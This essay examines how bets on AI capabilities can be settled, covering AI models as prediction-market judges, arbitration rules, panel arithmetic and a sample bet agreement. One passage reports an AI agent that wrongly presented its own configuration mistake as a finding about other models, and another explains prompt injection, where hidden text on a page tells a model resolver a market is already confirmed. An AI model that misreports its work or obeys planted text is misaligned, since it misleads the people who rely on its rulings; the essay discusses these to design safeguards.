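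Huxiu also argues that the disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, since the arguments would stop if it had. This is probably wrong, because general intelligence seems to be one of Gallie's essentially contested concepts, so people could keep disputing it whatever a system achieves. Forrester makes the opposite complaint, that critics keep moving the goalposts, and gives Marcus's bet as an example. But Marcus and Brundage published their list 20 months before Astra came out, so they can't have written it in response to Astra.

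The comparison also leaves unclear which system is supposed to qualify. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then converted it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society treats this as evidence of what OpenAI is developing, but not of what Astra can do alone. A question about whether OpenAI has created an AGI therefore needs a limit on counting separate systems together, as the Marcus–Brundage bet has.

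## AI models as judges

The people who resolve questions can be slow and expensive, and some have bet on the answer. A language model can read the rules, search the web and give a ruling within minutes, and it owns no shares in the market. Some people in the prediction market business therefore want models to resolve questions.

### Fixing the model and the prompt in advance

One detailed proposal is a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall. Whoever creates a market would name the exact version of the model that will resolve the market, the prompt the model will receive and the sources it may consult. A blockchain would store these choices so that nobody could change them later. Traders could read them before betting, and the model's answer would determine who gets paid.

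The publisher belongs to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in the field, and Hall advises startups and blockchain protocols. The firm would benefit if prediction markets grew, so the argument is worth checking carefully.

Hall's best point is that a model has nothing to gain from its ruling, whereas UMA's token holders can vote on questions they have bet on. The model also doesn't need to be right every time, because traders can learn how it tends to rule and allow for that in the price.

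Some of Hall's own examples are less convincing because the fault was in the source. One market on when a US government shutdown would end relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A model instructed to follow that website would have made the same ruling. A model would also have accepted the falsified map of Myrnohrad.

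Planted evidence is therefore a serious problem. Hall thinks it would be expensive to get a false story into a major news outlet, and recommends using several sources. But fixing the model and prompt lets an attacker test a false article on the same model and revise it until the model gives the answer they want. An attacker can't test an article on human voters in this way.

A web page can also contain instructions for the model, perhaps in text too small for people to see. This is called prompt injection. A hidden line might state that the market's operators have already confirmed a yes. A person who found the line would take it as a sign of fraud, but a model might act on it.

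Another problem with long bets is that companies retire old models. If Marcus and Brundage had named a model as their judge in December 2024, they might have picked GPT-4o, and would have needed OpenAI to keep it running until 2028. They could have avoided this by choosing a model that anyone can download and keep. But either model would be three years out of date by the deadline, and would have to assess work by much stronger systems.

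A popular model could also repeat one mistake in thousands of markets. Hall wants the industry to converge on a few standard combinations of model and prompt, so that traders can compare markets easily. If the standard model counts an invitation-only preview as a "release", every market that uses the word will have the same fault.

### Comparing models with UMA's voters

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested how often five models would rule as UMA's voters did on 259 resolved Polymarket markets that traders had disputed. The researchers gave the models the rules and told them to search only for information from before UMA's decision. Each model judged each market three times, and the majority answer counted.

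| Model | Agreed with UMA | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The last column shows that GPT-4o changed its answer on more than a third of the markets, so using the same model and prompt doesn't always produce the same ruling. Under Hall's proposal, the parties would also have to specify how many times to run the model and what to do if the answers differ.

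Agreement with UMA is an imperfect measure of accuracy because UMA is sometimes wrong. Its voters ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal that didn't exist, so a model that correctly answered no would be marked wrong. Suppose UMA rules correctly on 95% of disputes and a model agrees with it on 90%. If the model disagrees with UMA on every question that UMA got wrong, the model is right 95% of the time. If it repeats all of UMA's mistakes and adds its own, it is right only 85% of the time. The informative cases are the 27 markets where DeepSeek V3.1 and UMA disagreed, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

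The study also has no baseline. If 80% of the disputed markets resolved no, a program that always answered no would agree with UMA 80% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did. Traders and voters also argue about disputed markets in public before the vote, and the market price reflects what they expect. The models may have found this material on the web and used it to predict the vote without judging the question.

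The same researchers tested how well models could predict from a market's rules whether traders would dispute it. They used 1,098 events, half of which had led to disputes, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 57% correct. GPT-4o got only 40% because it flagged more of the undisputed events (about 46%) than of the disputed ones (26%). Reversing its answers would have given 60% correct, which is higher than Claude's score.

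Wen and colleagues concluded that disputes come mainly from unclear or changing evidence and have little to do with the wording of the rules. That may be true of Polymarket as a whole, where sport accounts for nearly a third of disputes and traders sometimes propose a result too early, but it is less likely to be true of questions that depend on a word like "understand". Still, a model's approval of a draft question is poor evidence that nobody will argue about it.

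### A resolver with a measured error rate

A better test compares a model with a careful person. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro researched each question, one of them with a different prompt. If the copies disagreed, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker.

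An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. The system had given two wrong answers and had failed to annul two questions. The researchers assumed beforehand that every error rate was equally likely, which gives an estimate of (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

This is a good result given how much human time the system saves. Resolving a question by hand took an average of 13 minutes even with AI help, so all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. But an error rate of 4.9% would still mean about 49 wrong rulings in every thousand markets. The questions were also easier than average to resolve. The system had written 14,073 and kept only the non-duplicates that other AI agents rated "great" for clarity and "very certainly" resolvable. AI capability was not among the 12 topics the researchers identified.

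The missed annulments are the most worrying errors for anyone betting on AI, because a judge that almost always finds an answer is dangerous when a question's wording doesn't determine one. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, which suggests that about 45 of the full set needed it. The system annulled five. The three Gemini agents would have annulled none, partly because they tended to rely on snippets from search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

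Models also had trouble establishing that something had *not* happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because the answer was in a database, so a lack of search results proved nothing. Many questions about AI pose the same difficulty. To confirm that "no AI has written 10,000 lines of bug-free code", a judge has to rule out successes that nobody publicised.

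Disagreement between the agents is a useful warning. They disagreed on 131 questions, which a person could check in about 28 hours. A person would also need to check a sample of the unanimous answers, since copies of one model often make the same mistake.

### Models already at work

Some markets on Manifold already have an AI manager. In *OpenAI (props)*, the AI can add new questions, clarify the rules and resolve questions when traders ask it to. A trader who had bought yes shares asked it to check whether OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 or a later model by 1 July 2026. The AI resolved the question yes, citing OpenAI's announcement of 23 April and several news reports. That ruling was easy, but the manager can also rewrite ambiguous wording after people have bet, which is harder to defend because it makes the AI both author and judge. The market has only seven traders and uses play money, so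 mistakes do little harm.

Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who consulted two AI models about AI-made games, also consulted them on her other predictions for 2026. One of these, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), was that an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Claude Fable judged that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, while GPT-5.6 Sol judged that it probably hadn't. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but marked the prediction unclear.

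Another prediction was about AI making a four-minute video with at least two characters and a coherent plot. Fable's first answer was that AI had achieved this. When Cotra asked the models for specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Asking for an example was a better test than asking for the models' opinions. When she published the predictions on Planned Obsolescence in January, she planned to rely on knowledgeable friends for tasks that were too expensive to test.

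Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which administers private disputes, has offered an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued entirely through documents. The system drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it and signs the final award. The parties can therefore hold a person responsible, but the safeguard depends on how carefully that person reviews the draft. A busy arbitrator who reads a confidently worded draft first may simply approve it. The association could check for this by having arbitrators decide a random sample of cases before seeing the drafts, then comparing the results.

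### When the judge and the contestant are both AI

A model has no obvious reason to favour either side in a dispute about sanctions or construction, but it does when judging work by another AI system or by itself. Researchers have found that models can favour their own output, a bias known as self-preference. If a model with this bias judged the Pulitzer task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, it might pass an AI novel that human readers would reject. Hiding the authors' names might not help, because the model could still favour writing in its own style.

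More capable models don't seem to be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study in which Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models. Greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. The size of the bias varies, though, and *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges only slightly favoured stories from their own model family. A slight bias won't change the verdict on a system that fails badly, but it could decide a close case.

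A judge also needs the skills to inspect the work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. As Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes, its researchers built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On two newer models it was far too generous:

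| Model | Human judges accepted | Automated judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. It would have been adequate for settling a bet on which model is better, but it would have wrongly settled a bet on whether either model could complete 10% of projects. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at using professional software.

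An AI that runs a test can also misread the result. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra once set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it reported this as a finding about the models' abilities. If an AI made the same mistake while settling a bet, a capable system could fail the test. Newer models may still need supervision on such work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

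Matters of taste are harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. A model that guessed at random would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, so even the best result is only modest evidence of skill.

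The human figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary pairs of proposals, because the researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores and the benchmark kept only choices in which they were strongly confident. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. As with UMA, agreeing with the experts doesn't prove that a model picked the better proposal, because nobody carried the proposals out.

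*rTaste* (2026) avoids that weakness by comparing agents' expectations with the results of the experiments they proposed. The agents predicted results better than a simple base rate would, but they were worse at judging their proposals than at making them. The study found no evidence that the experiment an agent chose as its best was better than the first one it wrote.

Many models change their answer when the order of two candidates is swapped, a bias that is easy to detect. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) therefore presents each pair in both orders and counts an answer as correct only if the model is right both times. A model that always picks the first candidate would get half the answers right in a single pass, but none under this rule. Anyone who uses a model to compare two texts should also try both orders, and treat the comparison as undecided if the answer changes.

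### Work that a model can safely take

| Task | Can a model do it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Read a date, rank or score from a named page | Yes | Save a copy of the page |
| Find evidence that an AI has done something | Yes | Require a specific example, and have a person check it |
| Mark many answers against a written list of points | Yes, as a first marker | Have people mark a random sample and any answers that could change the result |
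| Show that no AI has done something | Only as a researcher | Give both sides time to produce a counterexample |
| Decide what a disputed word means | No | Leave it to people whom both sides accept |
| Judge whether a book or discovery is good enough | No | Use human experts who don't know the author |

For the first three tasks, the parties should use models from at least two companies that did not make the system in question. They can let a model's ruling stand if nobody objects within a week, and have a person decide if somebody does. That would use the models' speed in easy cases without making them the final judges of hard ones.

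## Arbitration rules, panel arithmetic and a model agreement

If AI models shouldn't decide what a disputed word means, two people with a bet need human judges they both accept, and a way to appoint them after a quarrel has started. Companies that don't trust each other's courts have long handled this problem by agreeing in their contract on who will settle a dispute and how. People who bet on AI can borrow most of that procedure.

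### An expert or an arbitrator

In *expert determination*, the parties ask a specialist one technical question, such as what a company's shares are worth or whether a machine meets its specification. The specialist investigates and answers, usually without a hearing. In *arbitration*, one or more arbitrators hear both sides and decide the whole dispute, including what the contract means. Courts in most countries enforce arbitrators' awards under a 1958 treaty, but an expert's answer usually binds the parties only as a term of their contract.

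An expert is cheaper than an arbitrator and suits a question like "how many of these 300 answers are correct?" An arbitrator is better if the parties disagree about what "correct" means. Some contracts use both. A draft clause in the German Arbitration Institute's (DIS) *Model clause on Adjudication* (2023) lets a party get a quick decision from an expert and then take the same dispute to arbitrators, who assess the facts and the law afresh. That protects the parties against a bad expert, but it gives the loser little reason to accept the first decision. For a bet, it would be better to let the expert's count stand and have the judges decide only what the words mean.

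Judges who can't read code need help with the code task. The arbitration rules of UNCITRAL (2021), the United Nations commission on international trade law, let arbitrators appoint an independent expert to write a report. Both sides may comment on the report, examine any document the expert relied on and question the expert at a hearing. UNCITRAL's newer model clauses (2024) include one on technical advisers, for disputes in which the arbitrators might not understand the technical evidence without help.

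Many legal systems don't enforce bets, so the winner may not be able to collect the money through a court. The parties can avoid this problem by giving the stakes to a third person, who pays whichever side the judges choose.

### Appointing judges who don't suit everyone

Under UNCITRAL's main rules, there are three arbitrators unless the parties agree to have only one. Each side appoints one, and those two choose a third to preside. If one side appoints nobody within 30 days, or the two arbitrators can't agree on a third within 30 days, an *appointing authority* chooses. The parties should name this outsider in their contract. If they didn't, either side can ask the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to designate one. Neither side can therefore block the panel by refusing to cooperate, whereas Marcus or Brundage could.

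The authority normally chooses a single or presiding arbitrator with a *strike-and-rank list*. It sends both sides the same list of at least three names. Each side has 15 days to delete the people it objects to and number the others in order of preference, and the authority then appoints someone neither side deleted. Suppose Kim, Lopez and Mbeki are left, and one side ranks them 1, 2, 3 while the other ranks them 3, 1, 2. A simple method is to add the ranks and appoint the person with the lowest total, which here is Lopez with 3, against 4 for Kim and 5 for Mbeki.

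A party may delete every name, but it then gives up its influence, because the authority can choose whomever it likes. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's guide to its role, *UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules*, notes that the Court's head isn't limited to a fixed panel of candidates. That would help with a bet on AI, because a good judge of a film test might be a film editor who has never arbitrated anything.

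Candidates must disclose anything that could raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality, and must keep doing so after their appointment. A party that learns of a problem has 15 days to challenge the arbitrator. If the other side disagrees and the arbitrator won't step down, the appointing authority decides. A party can challenge its own appointee only for something it learned after the appointment, so it can't save a known problem to use if the hearing goes badly.

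In a dispute about AI, candidates for the panel should disclose shares in AI companies, consulting work, bets and public predictions. A professor who has written that machines will never understand stories may have no money at stake and still find it hard to rule that a machine has passed. Disclosing such opinions and letting each side strike the candidates it distrusts most is better than banning everyone with a published opinion, which would exclude many of the people who know the subject.

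### What the judges may decide, and who can overturn them

Arbitrators under the UNCITRAL rules must follow the terms of the contract. They may decide by their own sense of fairness only if the parties have expressly authorised it. For a bet, the judges must likewise apply the criteria as written unless the parties have given them power to consider the intent behind the criteria.

Each side has to prove the facts it relies on. The arbitrators decide by majority and give written reasons, unless the parties have agreed that reasons aren't needed. Reasons take time to write, but they show the loser that the arbitrators understood the argument, and they make it harder for an arbitrator to vote on instinct. If one side stops taking part, the arbitrators can continue without it. A party that notices a breach of the rules and doesn't object promptly normally loses the right to object.

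The award is final. Within 30 days, a party can ask the arbitrators to correct a miscalculation, explain the award or decide a claim they overlooked. Courts can set an award aside for a serious fault, such as denying one side a chance to present its case, but generally not because the arbitrators misjudged the evidence. A losing party may find this harsh, but a full appeal would mean paying for the dispute twice, and the second panel might be no better than the first.

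The faster version of UNCITRAL's arbitration rules uses one arbitrator, who has six months to decide, or nine in exceptional cases. Under both versions, the arbitrators can ask the two sides for equal deposits at the start, and the loser normally pays the costs.

*Final-offer arbitration* limits the judges further. In American baseball, a player and a club that disagree about salary each name a figure, and the arbitrators must choose one of the two. If the player asks for $6 million, the club offers $5 million and the arbitrators think he is worth $5.6 million, he gets $6 million, the closer figure. An extreme figure will probably lose, so each side has a reason to name a sensible one.

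A yes-or-no bet is already all-or-nothing in this way, so final offers are more useful for filling a gap in the terms, such as the page limit, *N*, that Marcus and Brundage left blank in their mathematics task. Brundage might propose 50 pages and Marcus 500, and a mathematician would pick the more reasonable number. They should do this before anyone knows how an AI system performs, because afterwards each man could propose the number that makes him win.

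### A jury drawn at random

Kleros, a dispute service that runs on a blockchain, replaces appointed arbitrators with a randomly chosen jury. In its example, a client called Alice hires Bob to build a website, and he stops answering her emails. She sends the case to Kleros, where the potential jurors include a software developer in Nairobi who decides such cases on the bus to work.

The parties first deposit a fee, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox The Rawlsian Veil of Ignorance and Blockchain Arbitration* (2023). People who want to be jurors commit tokens to a court that specialises in a subject, such as website quality. Software draws jurors at random, and someone who commits twice as many tokens is twice as likely to be drawn. The jurors decide by majority. Those who vote with the majority share the fee and the tokens of those who don't, according to Wolters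 Kluwer's *What can mediators learn from Kleros*.

This resembles UMA's token vote, but a large holder who has bet on the answer can't be sure of getting a seat on the jury. By the usual majority-vote formula, someone with 30% of the committed tokens would control a jury of three about 22% of the time, but a jury of 31 only about 1% of the time. According to Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0*, the number of jurors grows exponentially with each appeal, so an honest party can appeal a suspicious verdict to get a larger jury. The protection disappears if the attacker holds more than half the tokens, because a larger jury then makes the attacker more likely to win.

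The appeals also give jurors a reason to dissent. If four out of five jurors vote for the wrong answer and a later jury overturns it, the fifth juror receives all the fees and lost deposits from the first round. If the fee is $20 per juror and the deposit is $50, the lone dissenter gains $300 if the verdict is overturned and loses $50 if it stands. A juror who joins the other four gains $20 if it stands and loses $50 if it is overturned. Dissenting therefore earns more on average than joining the majority when the chance of a reversal is greater than one in six. UMA's voters have no such incentive to dissent when they expect the majority to be wrong.

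However, somebody has to pay for the appeal, and if the jury grows from 3 to 7, 15 and then 31, the last round costs about ten times as much as the first. Kleros acknowledges that it often can't prevent jurors from communicating, and it relies on appeals to correct any collusion. A random jury seems well suited to deciding whether a website matches what the customer ordered, but less suited to a question whose wording would confuse all 31 jurors in the same way.

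### When more judges help

The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet worked out how a majority's accuracy depends on the number of voters. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If *p* is 70%, the total is 78%. With five judges it is 84%.

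Judges' mistakes are rarely independent, because they all read the same criteria. Suppose that half the time all the judges adopt the same reading of a vague word, and that this reading is right 70% of the time. The panel is then no better than one judge. The other half of the time they judge independently, each with 70% accuracy, and a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Overall, the five-judge panel is right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 84% = 77% of the time.

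| Judges | Independent mistakes | One shared reading half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 85% |

Even thousands of judges couldn't be right more than 85% of the time. If the parties instead clarified the question, so that the judges fell back on a shared reading only a tenth of the time, five judges would be right 82% of the time. That is slightly better than eleven judges with the vague question, and much cheaper.

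Adding judges makes a panel less accurate if the wording misleads most people. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. A larger panel would also make the mistake look more authoritative.

When each side appoints one judge to a three-member panel, those two judges' votes can cancel out. If each appointee always votes for the side that chose them, the chair decides alone, and the panel is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single judge, who costs a third as much. The partisan judges may still help by making sure the chair hears both arguments, but the parties could do that themselves. Choosing all three judges from a strike-and-rank list seems better for most bets.

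Practice cases can show whether a panel needs more judges or a clearer question. More judges will help if the panel disagrees because one judge missed a scene and another misread a log, but the parties should rewrite the question if the judges split over whether "follow the plot" includes the subplot. Unanimity is harder to interpret. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time agree in only 37% of cases, so judges who nearly always agree are either much more accurate than that or share an interpretation the parties may not have intended. The parties can only tell which by comparing the verdicts with what they meant by the question.

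The judges should also write down their first votes before they discuss a case. Discussion can spread a mistake as well as correct one, and the written votes show what each judge thought before hearing the others.

### Waiting for a whole profession to agree

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of the seven mathematical problems known as the Millennium Prize Problems, in effect uses a very large panel and a long deadline. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, usually a refereed journal, then survive at least two years of examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute may consider articles, conferences and awards concerning the solution. If it thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts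 in the field, and makes the final decision after they report.

A wait like this gives many people with different training a chance to find an error, whereas the members of a small panel may all depend on one reading. But it can delay a decision for years. The institute awarded Grigori Perelman the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, about eight years after his proof.

The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, now shows that a conjecture can be proved without the proof having won the prize. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after checking that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved that statement, and that several independent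 programs accepted the proof.

Two weeks later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement historic but stressed that mathematicians still have to understand the proof. The institute acknowledged that its rules date from a time when computers could check much less, but argued that their principles remain valid because they concern acceptance through understanding as well as correctness. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, defining a proof as something that gives people insight, which they think this one doesn't.

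The Lean checks should be enough to win a bet that AI would help prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, because the proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether anyone enjoys reading it. A bet on whether Clay will pay is different, because the two-year wait rules out payment before late 2028. The institute's president has said that it hasn't decided who deserves the credit, according to IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude finished the proof brilliantly after he had steered it towards the right framework. A bet on what AI can do *alone* would therefore need a rule on how much steering a person may do.

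Credit was also a problem with the first Millennium Prize. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that Perelman declined the money because the institute hadn't included Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on.

Clay's secrecy would be a poor model for a bet. Clay gives no explanation to people whose solutions it rejects, and it normally keeps its deliberations private for 50 years. This is tolerable for a prize, because an unsuccessful candidate loses nothing they already had, but a person who loses a $20,000 bet will want to know why.

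### Designing the test with an opponent

Scientists who disagree sometimes design an experiment together, a method called *adversarial collaboration*. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) used it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* to study a famous mistake. When people read a description of Linda, who cares about social justice, many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

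Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if researchers asked how many out of 100 such women fit each description. He also thought some people had misread the word "and". Daniel Kahneman expected the mistake to survive in some of the versions that Hertwig proposed. They agreed on the experiments beforehand, and Barbara Mellers ran them as arbiter. Asking about numbers of women didn't remove the mistake by itself, but the mistake did disappear with Hertwig's wording once Mellers took the unrelated items off the list. The two men still interpreted the results differently, but they disagreed about much less than before.

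A larger collaboration, the Cogitate Consortium, tested two theories of consciousness and published its results in *Nature* in 2025. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with an important role for the front of the brain. Integrated information theory places the main activity towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and other researchers tested them with brain recordings from 256 people. The recordings didn't show the lasting synchronisation at the back that integrated information theory predicted, and they mostly lacked the burst of activity at the front that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared.

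The sides still disagreed about what this meant. Theorists could keep the main idea and blame the measurement or a secondary assumption. After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and objecting that the experiments hadn't tested its core ideas.

A related bet was easier to settle. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would work out how the brain produces consciousness. Koch conceded in 2023. He could do so without giving up his theory, because he only had to admit that nobody had yet shown it to be right.

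People who bet on AI can also expect their argument to continue after the bet is paid, so it helps if each side writes down beforehand what it would conclude if the system passed and if it failed. If the sceptic's answer for a pass is "I would still say that it doesn't understand", both sides know they are betting only on the test result.

### A model agreement for the film and code tasks

In the agreement below, the Backer bets that an AI system can do the tasks and the Doubter bets that it can't. The numbers are suggestions. Before signing, the parties choose an appointing authority and the judges, then try out the wording on practice cases.

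1. **Purpose.** We want to know whether one AI system can follow new films about as well as ordinary viewers, and write software for a non-expert with no more defects than professionals leave. If our wording is unclear, the judges choose the reading that best fits this purpose. They can't change a number, and they don't have to decide whether the system understands anything.

2. **Test conditions.** An independent tester, [name], runs both tests. By 1 June 2027 the Backer names one model version and gives the Doubter a full description of its harness. The same model and harness do both tasks, with up to $10,000 of computing for each. Nobody helps the system during a test, except that the client in the code task answers its questions.
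   - *Film:* The tester chooses 30 films released after 1 June. Five viewers and the system watch each film once, with sound and without internet access. They may keep written notes but can't go back to the film. Each then answers ten questions, writes a summary and marks the funny moments. The system passes if its score on the questions is at most five percentage points below the viewers' average, it invents things in no more summaries than the average viewer, and it marks funny moments at least as well as the weakest viewer. An answer that the system gives by breaking these conditions counts as wrong.
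   - *Code:* Ten organisations provide unpublished programs of more than 10,000 lines that professionals wrote for them, in the version first delivered. An employee who can't program asks the system for software that does the same job. Two teams of testers each spend ten hours on every program without knowing who wrote it. A defect is a crash, lost data, a security hole or behaviour that contradicts what the client asked for. The system passes if its ten programs have no more confirmed defects in total than the professionals' ten.

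3. **Evidence.** Only these tests count. The tester keeps complete logs and sends everything to both sides at the same time. A side that learns of a breach must object within seven days or lose the objection.

4. **Burden of proof.** The Backer has to show that the system passed. If the Backer names no system, the Doubter wins. A side that accuses the other of cheating has to show that cheating is more likely than not. Either side may concede a task at any time.

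5. **Appointment.** The appointing authority, [name], sends us seven names. Within 15 days, each side deletes up to two and ranks the others. The three people with the best combined ranks become the judges, and the next on the list is the reserve. The authority breaks ties, and acts alone if one side doesn't reply. Candidates disclose their investments, jobs, bets and public predictions about AI. Neither side contacts a judge without copying in the other.

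6. **Practice cases.** Before we signed, the judges decided the 12 practice cases attached to this agreement. Their rulings and reasons are part of it.

7. **Vote.** The judges decide the two tasks separately, and each task carries half the stake. They write down their first votes before discussing the case. Two votes out of three decide, and nobody may abstain.

8. **Deadline.** The tests end by 31 December 2027, and the judges decide by 31 March 2028. Abilities that appear after the tests don't count.

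9. **Void.** The judges remove a faulty film question from everyone's score. If they remove more than 60 of the 300, or if neither side is to blame for a test that can't go ahead, the task is void and each side gets its stake back. A difficult decision is not a reason to void.

10. **Costs.** Each side deposits half the expected cost before the tests. If one side doesn't pay, it loses. The winner gets their deposit back, and the loser pays for the tests and the judges.

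11. **Appeal.** Within 14 days, a side may appeal because of a calculation error, an interest that a judge didn't disclose, or a breach of this agreement that could have changed the result. It can't appeal because it disagrees with the judges' view of the evidence or the wording. The appointing authority picks one new person, who corrects the error, orders a partial retest or rejects the appeal within 30 days. That decision is final.

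12. **Publication.** Whoever wins, the judges publish the scores, their reasons and any dissent within 30 days. They leave out the organisations' private code. Each side may add 300 words on what it thinks the result means, along with what it wrote before the test.

At ordinary hourly rates, the film test might cost about $16,000, the code testers $30,000 and the judges $13,500, even if the organisations take part for free in return for a working program. Spending that much makes sense for a bet of several hundred thousand dollars, or if a research group pays because it wants the results. For a $2,000 bet, the parties could use one judge and ten films, and let the judge decide the code task from published evidence.

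The practice cases should be awkward. One might be an answer of "hard to say" about a film with an open ending, and another might be a booking program that crashes only on 29 February. The judges should see some cases that help the Backer and some that help the Doubter. If either party can't accept a ruling, they can easily change the wording or call off the bet before they sign.

### A disputed film test

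Suppose the viewers average 84% on the film questions, which sets the pass mark at 79%, or 237 correct answers out of 300. The system gets 239. It also does well enough on the summaries and the funny moments, so it seems to have passed by two answers.

Three days after receiving the logs, the Doubter objects. The harness saved one still picture per minute of each film, and the system looked at saved pictures when it answered 14 of the questions, 11 of them correctly. The Doubter argues that this counts as going back to the film. The Backer replies that viewers remember images too, and that the Doubter received a description of the harness in June and should have objected then.

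The judges first decide whether the objection came too late. The description mentioned a "memory module" but not pictures, so they rule that the Doubter couldn't have known. They then turn to a practice case in which they had let a system keep written notes but not a copy of the film. Saved pictures fall somewhere between the two. In their first written votes, two judges treat the pictures as a partial copy and one treats them as memory. Nobody changes their mind in the discussion.

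The bet now depends on how the judges treat the 14 questions. The Backer asks them to remove the questions, as they would remove faulty ones. The system would then have 228 correct answers out of 286, or 79.7%, and would still pass if the viewers' average stayed at 84%. But the questions were not faulty, and clause 2 counts an answer as wrong if the system broke the conditions to give it. The system therefore scores 228 out of 300, or 76%, and fails.

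The Backer can't appeal over the meaning of "go back to the film", because clause 11 excludes disagreements about wording. The Doubter wins the film half of the stake, and the code task goes ahead separately.

The ruling is reasonable, but the dissenting judge has a good argument. One picture per minute is probably less than most viewers remember, and the test was meant to compare the system with them. Two more judges might have changed the vote, but a 13th practice case about saved pictures would have prevented the dispute. Because the judges publish the scores, their reasons and the dissent, anyone who thinks the pictures should count can see that the system would have passed.
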